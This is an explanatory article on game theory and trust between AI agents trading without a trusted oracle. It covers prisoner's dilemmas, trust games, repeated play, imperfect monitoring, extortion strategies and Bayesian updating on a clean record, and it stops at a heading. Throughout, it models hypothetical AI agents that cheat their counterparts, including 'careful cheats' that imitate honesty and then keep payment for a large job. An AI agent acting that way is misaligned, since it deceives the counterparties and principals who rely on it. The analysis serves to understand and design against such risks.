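# Trust and cooperation among AI agents without a trusted oracle: what game theory shows

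## What trust between agents means, and what an oracle would provide

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents are now built on large language models. When two agents with different principals trade, each depends on what the other will do, and often neither can make the other keep its promises. Economists studied this problem among people and firms long before software could negotiate. Most of their tools come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A trusted outside party, such as a bank or a court, can remove much of the problem, and the question is how far agents can manage without one.

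In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). In October, agents at a developers' event in Abu Dhabi bought coffee and paid each other for services without human approval, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the common protocols for such agents specify how they communicate but not whether they should trust each other.

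### A deal between strangers

A buyer's agent wants a manual translated, and a seller's agent it has never met offers to do it. The buyer's agent pays in prepaid computing credits that its principal can spare, so handing them over lowers the buyer's payoff by 1 and raises the seller's by 2. A proper translation lowers the seller's payoff by 1 and raises the buyer's by 2. Each side can cheat. The buyer's agent can send credits that turn out to be void, and the seller's agent can return a careless translation that a buyer who doesn't read the language won't catch at once.

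In this setting, an agent cooperates when it gives up something to provide the other agent with a larger benefit, and defects when it refuses. Suppose each agent starts with 1 and can give it up to provide the other with 2. If both cooperate, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If both defect, each keeps its 1. If only one cooperates, the defector ends with 1 + 2 = 3 and the cooperator with 0.

| Buyer's payoff, seller's payoff | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
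|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both must act before either can inspect what it has received. If the seller does the work, the buyer gets 2 by paying and 3 by cheating. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by cheating. The buyer gains 1 by cheating in either case, and the same is true for the seller. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets it between two AI agents, with a slightly larger gain from cooperation. Defection is again a strictly dominant strategy, meaning that it gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

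A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because an agent that switches to defection alone raises its payoff from 2 to 3. Payoffs in ordinary money are less tidy but have the same order. If work costs the seller 1, is worth 3 to the buyer and has a price of 2, the buyer's payoff is 3 for cheating an honest seller, 1 for an honest deal, 0 for no deal and −2 for being cheated. The corresponding payoffs for the seller are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

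Cooperation can fail even when agents aren't hostile. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the service's quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality (2 each if they tie). When both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until both choose 0. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2. Both agents want mostly the same thing as the people they serve, but the small difference in their goals, created by the bonus, is enough to drive the service's quality to 0.

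Markets with agents on both sides already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week without a human approving any deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Trust was easy in this market because Anthropic ran it, set up every agent and knew every principal, and the employees were colleagues who swapped the goods in person. The buyer and the seller of the translation have none of these advantages.

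### When one side moves first

In most deals, one agent acts before the other. Suppose the buyer's agent pays first, with credits that the seller can verify, and the seller's agent then decides whether to translate. If the buyer does not pay, each gets a payoff of 1. If the buyer pays and the seller translates, each gets 2. If the seller keeps the credits without translating, the buyer gets 0 and the seller gets 3. A seller that cares only about its own payoff will therefore keep the credits, and a buyer that foresees this will not pay.

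The buyer no longer gains by cheating but still risks being cheated. Its decision depends only on the probability *q* that the seller will do the work. Paying yields 2*q* on average and refusing yields 1, so paying is worthwhile when *q* is above one half. This is a trust game, which Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* as effectively a one-sided prisoner's dilemma.

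Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, tested a version on people, with real money. Each member of a pair received $10. The first mover could send any part of it to their partner, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner chose how much to return. Each pair played once, under complete anonymity, which ruled out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment. If both players care only about their own money, the partner returns nothing and the first mover, expecting that, sends nothing.

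However, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook's account of the experiment. On average, they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 partners whose first mover sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, while about as many returned more than the first mover had sent (EconPort counts twelve, and *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the same game, counts eleven). First movers had no way to tell which kind of partner they had.

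### What trust is

Trust means accepting a risk of loss because one expects another agent to act as hoped. It requires risk because a guarantee would make trust unnecessary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* observes. It also requires the expectation, since a buyer that pays for a translation without expecting to receive it is gambling or making a gift.

Trustworthiness is the property of the trusted agent that makes this expectation correct. Here the buyer does the trusting and the seller may or may not be trustworthy, so either property can exist without the other. A buyer that trusts a cheating seller ends with 0 instead of the 1 it could have kept. If it distrusts an honest seller, it ends with 1 instead of 2 and never discovers the mistake, because the deal that would have revealed the seller's honesty did not take place. More trust therefore helps only when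 the trusted agents are trustworthy.

Cooperation is an action that agents can take for reasons unrelated to trust. A buyer may pay because a court would otherwise force it to. Confidence in the other side doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the simultaneous game, a buyer that is certain of receiving a good translation still gets 3 by cheating and only 2 by paying.

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, whereas a person who breaks faith betrays them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites Karen Jones's view that machinery can only be relied on and that trust is reserved for agents, "natural or artificial", because only things with wills can bear goodwill. Katherine Hawley bases the distinction on commitment instead. Someone who eats a colleague's leftovers every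 day relies on the colleague to bring too much lunch, but has no ground to feel betrayed when there are no leftovers, because the colleague never undertook to provide them.

Goodwill and betrayal are awkward notions to apply to software. Game theory offers a plainer test, which is whether an agent's conduct depends on what it stands to gain. A worn clock fails at the same rate whatever the stakes. A strategic agent, which cooperates only while that serves its own payoff, may deliver a hundred small jobs and then take payment for a large one without delivering it. An agent built on a language model is a machine too, but if its choices vary with what its principal stands to gain, its past reliability is much weaker evidence of future conduct than the clock's.

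Some social scientists treat trust as nothing more than the probability *q*. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trusting someone as thinking them likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that the word "trust" then adds nothing to "risk" and that economics could drop it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, answer that an agent cannot decide what to do about its doubts from a probability alone. In the translation example, *q* could be 0.4, too low to justify paying, either because the seller is willing but bad at technical German or because the seller is able but dishonest. In the first case, the remedy is a trial page or an easier text, and a penalty would accomplish little. In the second, a trial page proves nothing and a penalty may be the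 right remedy.

They also complain that game theorists see a prisoner's dilemma wherever there is trust. They rightly point out that partners who fully share a goal still depend on each other's competence, and that trusting someone can give them a reason to live up to it. The buyer and seller represent cases where interests partly conflict, and an agent that passes every test of honesty in such a game may still translate badly.

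### Two ways to measure it

Experimenters usually measure trust by the cooperative act itself, such as the dollars sent in the investment game of 1995. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses an outcome with one of its causes. If trust is defined as cooperation, nobody can test whether trust increases cooperation. The measure also picks up other motives. *Reciprocal Motives* notes that a first mover may send money out of generosity, and *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) gives some reason to think that many do. Across many experiments the return on money sent is about zero, so people who sent it purely as an investment would have to keep making the same bad investment.

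The alternative is to measure trust by how little an agent checks. If a second translator's opinion costs 0.5, a buyer that orders one for every job gives up half of what it gains from dealing. A buyer that stops ordering them saves that money but takes on a risk. Perret and colleagues define trust as this reduction in monitoring, and have also tested the definition as a model. The definition is useful for AI agents because an observer can count checks without knowing what happens inside the program.

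But agents can skip checks for reasons other than trust: checking may take more resources than before, the job may be too small to matter, or the agents may not be programmed to check. Perret and colleagues address the last case by counting only strategies that start by monitoring and monitor less after a run of good conduct. This measure doesn't work for one-off encounters. It can't show how far the first movers of 1995 trusted, because they had nothing to monitor before they handed over their money. Precautions also make trust harder to identify. A parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car has reduced the risk, but most people wouldn't say the parent has stopped trusting the teenager. It seems best to keep defining trust as the acceptance of risk, and to treat a fall in checking as good evidence of trust when the resources needed for a check and the size of the job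 have stayed the same.

### Six services of an outside party

An oracle is an outside party that all the agents believe and that reports facts, such as who an agent is, what it did or whether its work was good. Blockchain developers use the word more narrowly, for a service that feeds outside data to a program on the chain. A trusted third party is an outside party that agents rely on to carry out or enforce a deal, such as an escrow service that holds a buyer's credits until a translation arrives. If the escrow service also reports whether the translation is good, it is an oracle too.

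Between them, such parties could provide six services.

| Service | What the buyer's agent would get from it |
|---|---|
| Predict a partner's conduct | An estimate of *q* before it pays |
| Keep a shared record | The seller's past deals, in a version that every agent accepts |
| Fix identities | Assurance that this seller is the one with that record, and is not also posing as nine others |
| Judge quality | A verdict on the translation |
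| Certify the program | Evidence of which program the seller's agent runs |
| Enforce the deal | Credits released only on delivery, or a penalty for cheating |

A perfect prediction of the other agent's move is useless in the simultaneous version of the game, where defecting earns a payoff 1 higher whatever the prediction. It is valuable to a buyer that must pay first, but only because it helps that buyer avoid cheats, and it does not make any seller honest.

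Enforcement changes the incentive to defect. Suppose a third party fines every defector an amount *f*. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 3 − *f*, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − *f*, while cooperating yields 0. Any fine above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. But the enforcer must know who cheated, which requires judging quality. If its verdict on each agent is wrong with probability *e*, it sometimes fines honest agents and lets cheats go, and the fine must exceed 1/(1 − 2*e*). That threshold is 1.25 when one verdict in ten is wrong and 2 when one in four is wrong, and no fine is large enough when at least half are wrong.

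A shared record has some effect even when it names no one and carries no penalty. Berg and colleagues repeated their experiment with new subjects, each of whom first received a report of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. The experimenters were acting as an oracle, since everyone had the same report and had reason to believe it. First movers sent hardly more than before, $5.36 on average, but partners returned $6.46, so first movers gained an average of $1.10 where they had previously lost 50 cents. With 28 pairs, the difference in repayments was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so this is suggestive at best. To guide the choice of a particular partner, a record needs names that agents cannot change. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, point out that where nobody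 fixes identities, an agent can defect and appear as a different agent at the next encounter.

Certification is the only one of these with no close counterpart among people. A person cannot let others inspect the procedure they will use to decide whether to keep a promise, but others can in principle read a program.

### Three meanings of "without an oracle"

People who want agents to do without an oracle may want any of three things.

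"Without a trusted oracle" may mean that there is no source of truth. For example, a buyer says that a translation is worthless, the seller says that it is excellent, and there is no one whose word both accept. A court may still have the power to fine either of them, but it has only their two accounts to go on.

The lack of a trusted oracle may mean that there is no enforcer. Both agents and everyone else may then know exactly what happened, but nobody can enforce a penalty, and the victim can respond only through how it acts in the future. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that cooperative game theory assumes some mechanism through which coalitions can enforce their agreements, while non-cooperative game theory does not. Despite its name, non-cooperative game theory is the branch they use to study cooperation.

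Or they may mean that there is no central operator. The agents still want facts and enforcement, but not from a single company or authority that everyone must trust. Mastercard's approach relies on such an operator by design. In a Singapore pilot described in The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, a business issues credentials and spending limits to its agent through Mastercard, and the merchant learns from them whom the agent represents. SAGA, a security system for agents, also depends on one trusted provider. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) judges it strong within a single administrative domain but says a wider network would want to avoid depending on such a provider.

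Reid and colleagues classify agent systems in much the same way. Inside one organisation, trust is based on provenance, because the organisation knows where its agents came from. On a shared platform, trust depends on the platform's rules. In open environments, which have no governing body, trust is "verified or absent". They found in August 2026 that technical standards for verifying agents' identities existed, but that there was no widely trusted issuer of such identities.

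A design can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Two agents that expect to deal with each other again may not need an enforcer, since each can withhold future business, but each must still be able to tell whether the other cheated. A public ledger maintained by many independent computers can hold the buyer's credits and release them by a fixed rule, which removes the need for a central operator. But the ledger cannot establish whether the translation is good, so the rule for releasing the credits depends on information from outside it.

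## How repeated play sustains cooperation between two agents

If the buyer and the seller expect to trade again, the prospect of losing later deals can deter cheating in place of an enforcer's fine. Whether it does depends on how likely those deals are.

In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game, called the stage game, round after round. The continuation probability δ is the chance that another round follows the current one. At δ = 0.9, the agents play 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds on average. Economists often interpret δ as patience, the weight a person gives to tomorrow's money compared with today's, and the mathematics is the same under both interpretations. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, find the probability interpretation more natural for software because a machine can always fail, and they doubt that a program should discount the future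 as people do.

### When the future outweighs a cheat

Suppose both agents play grim trigger, which means that each cooperates until one of them defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, so it expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

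2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the agents expect to play two rounds, including the current one, so even a short relationship can support cooperation if its end is uncertain.

In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating once divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. Burkov and Chaib-draa use a version in which mutual cooperation is worth more, and their threshold is 1/3. When the deal is paid in ordinary money at a price of 2, the seller needs a δ of at least 1/2, but the buyer needs at least 2/3 because it saves the whole price by cheating. Lowering the price reduces the δ the buyer needs and raises the δ the seller needs. At a price of about 1.73, both need a δ of about 0.58, which is the lowest δ that can sustain this deal at any price.

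If the buyer pays first with credits that the seller can verify, only the seller can cheat. The seller still needs a δ of at least 1/2, but the buyer's patience no longer matters, because a buyer that doesn't pay gets no translation.

The same arithmetic limits how large a job the buyer can safely offer. Future deals of the usual size are worth δ/(1 − δ) more to the seller than no deals, or 9 at δ = 0.9. Cheating on a job *k* times the usual size gains the seller *k*. So even a seller that has delivered a hundred small jobs has reason to deliver one eight times as large, but not one ten times as large.

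### Credible threats and the folk theorem

A threat deters cheating only if the victim would carry it out. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed the strategies. Grim trigger is such an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma because, after a defection, each agent expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. There are infinitely many histories and ways to deviate, but when δ is below 1, it is enough to check that no agent can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it.

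Grim trigger can fail in other games. Burkov and Chaib-draa construct one in which a cheated agent averages −2 a round if it punishes forever, but −1 if it keeps cooperating with the cheat. The cheated agent would back down, so the threat of permanent punishment doesn't deter cheating.

The folk theorem generalises the result about grim trigger. Suppose two agents know each other's payoffs, observe every action perfectly and face no known last round. Then if δ is close enough to 1, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In the translation game that lowest payoff is 1, which an agent can guarantee itself by defecting.

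"Any feasible pair" includes unfair ones. Suppose the seller botches every third manual and translates the rest properly, while the buyer pays for all of them. The buyer averages 4/3 and the seller 7/3. Both averages are above 1, and the threat of permanent defection keeps both agents to this pattern if δ is at least about 0.83. The buyer knows in advance that every third manual will be botched, but pays anyway because refusing would mean losing the good translations too.

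Software's limited memory matters little here. Grim trigger needs only a record of whether anyone has ever defected. Burkov and Chaib-draa report Kalai and Stanford's proof that a program with finitely many internal states can approximate any subgame-perfect equilibrium as closely as desired. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

### A known last round

Suppose the two agents have a contract for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round there is no future business to lose, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so the agents defect in every round. It also applies to a contract with an uncertain end if the number of rounds has an upper limit. If the contract can't run beyond a thousand rounds, cooperation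 fails in round 1,000 and therefore in every round before it.

People often don't play as backward induction predicts. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and they often cooperated even though both knew when the game would end. Backward induction requires each agent to be certain that the other is strategic, and a small doubt can restore cooperation in the early rounds. Still, a fixed end date gives an agent a reason to cheat near the end, and principals can easily remove that reason by leaving the end date open.

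### Errors and feuds

Credits can get lost in transfer, and a sound translation can arrive corrupted. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* uses the usual model of such noise, in which each action is reversed with a small probability ε. If two agents play grim trigger and each errs in 1 per cent of rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and both agents then defect for the rest of the relationship.

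Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action, so it punishes each defection for only one round. But when both agents play it, a single error can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose the buyer's payment fails once by accident. The seller defects in the next round, the buyer retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating, so each gets an average of 1.5 from payoffs of 3 and 0. A second error can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long relationship, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, and each agent averages 1.5, however rare the errors are.

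Tit-for-tat's threat is also not fully credible. At δ = 0.9, a victim that retaliates against another tit-for-tat agent starts the alternation and expects a total of about 15.8, but it expects 20 if it forgives the defection and both return to cooperation. Forgiving is better for the victim at any δ above 1/2, so a pair of tit-for-tat agents is not in subgame-perfect equilibrium for those values.

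Generous tit-for-tat cooperates whenever its partner has just cooperated, and forgives a defection with probability *g*. If *g* is too high, the partner does better by defecting. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now, but raises its chance of receiving cooperation in the next round from *g* to 1, which adds 2(1 − *g*) to its expected payoff. If another round is practically certain, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2(1 − *g*) is at least 1, so *g* can be at most 1/2. When both agents use the strategy with *g* = 1/2, an accidental defection leads to one retaliation on average before cooperation resumes.

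*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, *g* can be at most 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* the benefit to the partner. With the payoffs used here, the limit becomes 1 − 1/(2δ) if the future is less certain, which is 0.44 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 1/2. Noise also lowers the limit, because errors reduce the difference between how an agent treats cooperators and how it treats defectors. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives the limit for agents that take turns to move. With the same payoffs, it falls from 0.5 to 0.375 when one action in ten goes wrong, and cooperative strategies of this kind stop being equilibria when the error rate reaches one in four.

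The table compares the strategies over a long relationship with very rare errors.

| Strategy | Average payoff with a copy of itself | Average payoff it gives a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 |

An agent with a longer memory can be more lenient towards single errors. Glynatsi and colleagues studied strategies that count the partner's defections in the last *n* rounds. To sustain cooperation, each counted defection must lower the agent's chance of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*). With a memory of two rounds and the payoffs used here, an agent can still cooperate with probability 3/4 after one defection and 1/2 after two.

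Agents that deal with many partners at once can also confuse one partner's record with another's. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, simulated 24 conditional cooperators and one constant defector on a grid, where players mixed up their last two partners half the time. When the 24 played tit-for-tat, defection spread from the one defector to everyone. When they forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffered a loss. Keeping a separate record of each partner should be easy for software, though less so for an agent that handles all its partners in one long conversation.

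### When the agents see only a signal

So far, each agent could eventually see what the other did. Often, though, an agent sees only a signal of the other's action. Monitoring is public if both agents see the same signal and private if each sees its own.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members can observe the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member is secretly overproducing or that demand is weak. In their model, the members respond to a low price with a price war of fixed length and then go back to restricting output. Price wars occur even though no member cheats, because members would profit from cheating if low prices never triggered one.

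Suppose the translation depends on both agents' contributions, and both can see only whether it passes a public test. It passes with probability 0.9 if both cooperated and 0.5 if one cheated. Cheating gains an agent 1 and raises the chance of failure by 0.4, so to deter it, the punishment after each failure must reduce the cheat's later payoffs by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. Honest agents also fail one test in ten, so if both bear the punishment, each loses at least 0.25 a round on average. They end up with at most 1.75 a round instead of 2, and greater patience doesn't raise that limit. If the translation passes with probability 0.8 when one agent cheats, the punishment must be at least 10. Honest agents then lose at least 1 a round, which leaves them no better off than permanent defection.

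The waste arises because the test doesn't identify which agent cheated, so both are punished. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed how to avoid it. Their central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of signals. Separate tests of the buyer's credits and the seller's text would meet this condition. The agents could then shift payoffs from the likely cheat to the likely victim instead of both losing, and a version of the folk theorem holds again if they are patient enough.

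Patience and monitoring accuracy have to be considered together. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a limit on the strength of incentives from both in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. Two software agents could split a translation into a thousand tiny deals, which would bring the discount factor δ close to 1. But if each deal revealed only a thousandth as much about the partner's conduct, they might gain little from the split.

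Under private monitoring, the agents may no longer agree on what happened. The buyer receives a corrupted file and believes the seller cheated, while the seller believes it delivered good work. If the buyer now withholds payment, the seller can't tell punishment from cheating. Mailath and Morris (2006) point out that the agents have no public history to coordinate on in such games. They also show that some strategies designed for public signals still work if the two agents' histories are nearly the same.

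Another, less obvious difficulty arises if the buyer is certain that the seller cooperates in equilibrium, because it must then interpret every bad file as an accident. If the seller has no sign that the file was bad, punishing the seller would only start a cycle of retaliation, so the buyer prefers to do nothing. A seller that foresees this can cheat without being punished.

Theorists found a way around the problem by making the agents randomise. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) shows that cooperation can survive private signals if the signals are accurate enough and the agents are patient. Generous tit-for-tat illustrates the idea when its forgiveness is set exactly at the limit. Cooperating then lowers the partner's current payoff by 1 and raises its expected future payoff by 1. The partner is therefore indifferent between its two actions and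 doesn't need to work out what the other agent saw. Equilibria in which no agent needs beliefs about what the others saw are called belief-free. *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) extends the folk theorem to a broad class of games with any finite number of players, without letting the players communicate.

These results are less reassuring for real agents than they look. The economist Yuval Heller found that belief-free equilibria generally don't survive small changes in how potential partners behave. Keeping a partner indifferent also requires knowing δ exactly. At δ = 0.9, an agent must be about 56 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. With that gap, if δ is really 0.8, the partner gains only 0.89 times what it gives up by cooperating, so it defects. If δ is really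 0.95, it gains 1.06 times what it gives up, so it always cooperates, which brings back the buyer that never punishes.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, made this objection precise by requiring the same strategy to be optimal for all sufficiently high values of δ. With perfect monitoring, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma easily meets this requirement, since agents need to know only that δ is above a threshold. With private signals whose errors are independent of each other, only permanent defection meets it.

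Communication may offer a better remedy. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) lets players tell each other what they observed, and identifies conditions under which a folk theorem holds without relying on indifference. Software agents can easily exchange reports after every deal, but their strategies must give them a reason to report honestly.

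### Many equilibria

Even with perfect monitoring and δ = 0.99, both agents may defect forever. If each expects the other to defect whatever happens, neither can gain by cooperating. Permanent defection is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every value of δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it the predicted result. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that almost any pattern of behaviour over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with subgame perfection. Seeing two agents cheat each other for a month therefore doesn't show that either is making a mistake.

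An agent's best strategy therefore depends on what it expects its partner to do. Suppose it thinks its partner plays grim trigger with probability *x* and otherwise always defects. Playing grim trigger is then at least as good as always defecting if *x* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is one ninth at δ = 0.9 and two thirds at δ = 0.6. At δ = 1/2, where cooperation is barely an equilibrium, the agent must be certain that its partner plays grim trigger. Cooperation is much less risky when δ is well above 1/2, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

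### Tournaments and extortion

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare strategies. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won by earning steady payoffs from many partners, although an agent that plays it never scores more than its current partner.

Later tournaments weaken the case for tit-for-tat as a general rule. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes strategies that were trained against more than 170 opponents and then won standard tournaments against all of them. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports that none of 195 strategies did well in every kind of setting across thousands of tournaments. A strategy's success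 depends on which others enter. In 2004, a team from Southampton University took the first three places in one tournament by entering 60 programs that recognised one another, most of which sacrificed their own scores to raise those of a few.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised the field in 2012 by proving that one player can unilaterally fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. Some strategies that do this amount to extortion. Suppose the seller cooperates with probability 5/7 after the buyer has cooperated and never after the buyer has defected. If the buyer cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, the seller cooperates in 5*x*/7. Compared with mutual defection, the buyer then gains 3*x*/7 a round and the seller gains 9*x*/7, which is three times as much whatever the buyer does. The buyer does best by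 always cooperating, which gives it an average of 1.43 a round and the seller 2.29.

But a buyer can refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous players did, because people gave up some of their own payoff to punish them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion did better than generosity when the game was long and people knew what kind of opponent they faced, although some people still refused to cooperate. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that punishment was less effective when players earned a bonus for outscoring their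 partner. This may matter to principals who judge their agents by comparing them with others.

Extortion also does badly against itself. If two such sellers met, each would cooperate only 5/7 as often as the other, so cooperation would die out and both would get 1. This fits Adami and Hintze's finding, which *The Art of War* reports, that Press–Dyson strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations unless they can identify their opponents.

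The prospect of future deals can thus give both agents a reason to cooperate without an enforcer, provided that each can observe well enough what the other does. But this cooperation is little evidence of the partner's character. At δ = 0.9, even a seller that cares only about its own payoff has reason to deliver every ordinary job. A seller that would never cheat delivers them too, so after fifty good translations the buyer still doesn't know which kind it has hired.

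## What a record of cooperation reveals about an agent

After fifty good translations, the buyer may consider giving the seller a much larger job. The usual case for doing so runs as follows:

1. The seller cooperated in every past deal.
2. A seller that wasn't trustworthy would probably have cheated in at least one of them.
3. So this seller is probably trustworthy.
4. The same agent will do the next job.
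5. So it will probably do the next job honestly, however much it could gain by cheating.

The same record also supports a more modest argument. If the next job is like the earlier ones, whatever made the seller cooperate before will probably make it cooperate again. This holds even for a seller with no scruples, but it justifies only more jobs of the usual kind. To justify the larger job, the buyer must rely on the claim that an untrustworthy seller would have cheated by now.

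Consistent conduct wins trust whether or not the agent deserves it. In *The Trust-Building Game*, Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025) model a player who earns trust this way, and mention intelligence officers who pretend to be harmless to gain trust.

### Updating on a clean record

Game theorists call an agent's hidden disposition its type. Suppose the seller is either committed to honesty, in which case it always delivers, or strategic. The buyer initially puts the probability of commitment at 0.2. If a strategic seller would have cheated in 10 per cent of rounds, it had a chance of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of getting through 20 rounds without cheating. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the seller is committed is now

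0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.67.

The result depends heavily on how often a strategic seller would have cheated.

| Share of rounds in which a strategic seller cheats | Probability of commitment after 20 clean rounds | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a strategic seller imitates an honest one perfectly, the buyer can't learn which type it faces, however many rounds they play. This is normal when repeated play sustains cooperation, because the incentives that make a strategic seller behave reliably also make its behavior useless as evidence of its type.

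A real pool of sellers would probably contain both careless and careful cheats. Suppose 20 per cent of sellers are honest, 40 per cent are careless cheats who cheat in one round in ten, and 40 per cent are careful cheats who imitate honesty perfectly. A long clean record rules out the careless cheats but leaves two imitators for every honest seller, so the probability that a seller with such a record is honest never exceeds one third.

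The buyer learns more from jobs on which a strategic seller would have cheated. Suppose the buyer is 90 per cent sure that such a seller would keep the payment and not deliver on a job ten times the usual size. One honest delivery of that job raises the probability that the seller is committed from 0.2 to 0.71, a larger increase than 20 ordinary rounds produce, even when strategic sellers are careless. But the buyer has a 72 per cent chance of losing its payment for the job.

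### How much the buyer can put at risk

The record is still useful to a buyer that doesn't know the seller's type, provided that the buyer keeps the seller's one-off gain from cheating no higher than the value of the seller's future deals. A strategic seller will cheat for any larger gain. If the buyer stops dealing after a single cheat, those future deals are worth 4 at δ = 0.8, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99.

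The number of past deals does not affect the limit, because a strategic seller compares the gain from cheating with the value of the deals still to come. A thousand ordinary deliveries can show only that, at the time of each one, the seller's future deals were together worth at least 1 to it. They don't show that its future deals are now worth 9, and that value can drop without warning if the seller's principal decides to leave the market.

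The limit applies to the total of all payments that the seller could keep at once. If the buyer has paid in advance for twelve ordinary jobs, the seller can gain 12 by abandoning them all, even though no single job is large. The buyer can reduce the amount at risk by splitting a large job into parts and paying for each part after the previous one arrives, as long as the buyer has some use for an unfinished translation.

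Above the limit, the buyer's payoff depends on the seller's type. For a job of size 10 with payment in advance, the buyer gains 10 from an honest seller and loses 10 to a strategic one. The buyer therefore loses 6 on average if the probability that the seller is honest is still 0.2, and gains about 3.5 if it is 0.67.

### Starting small

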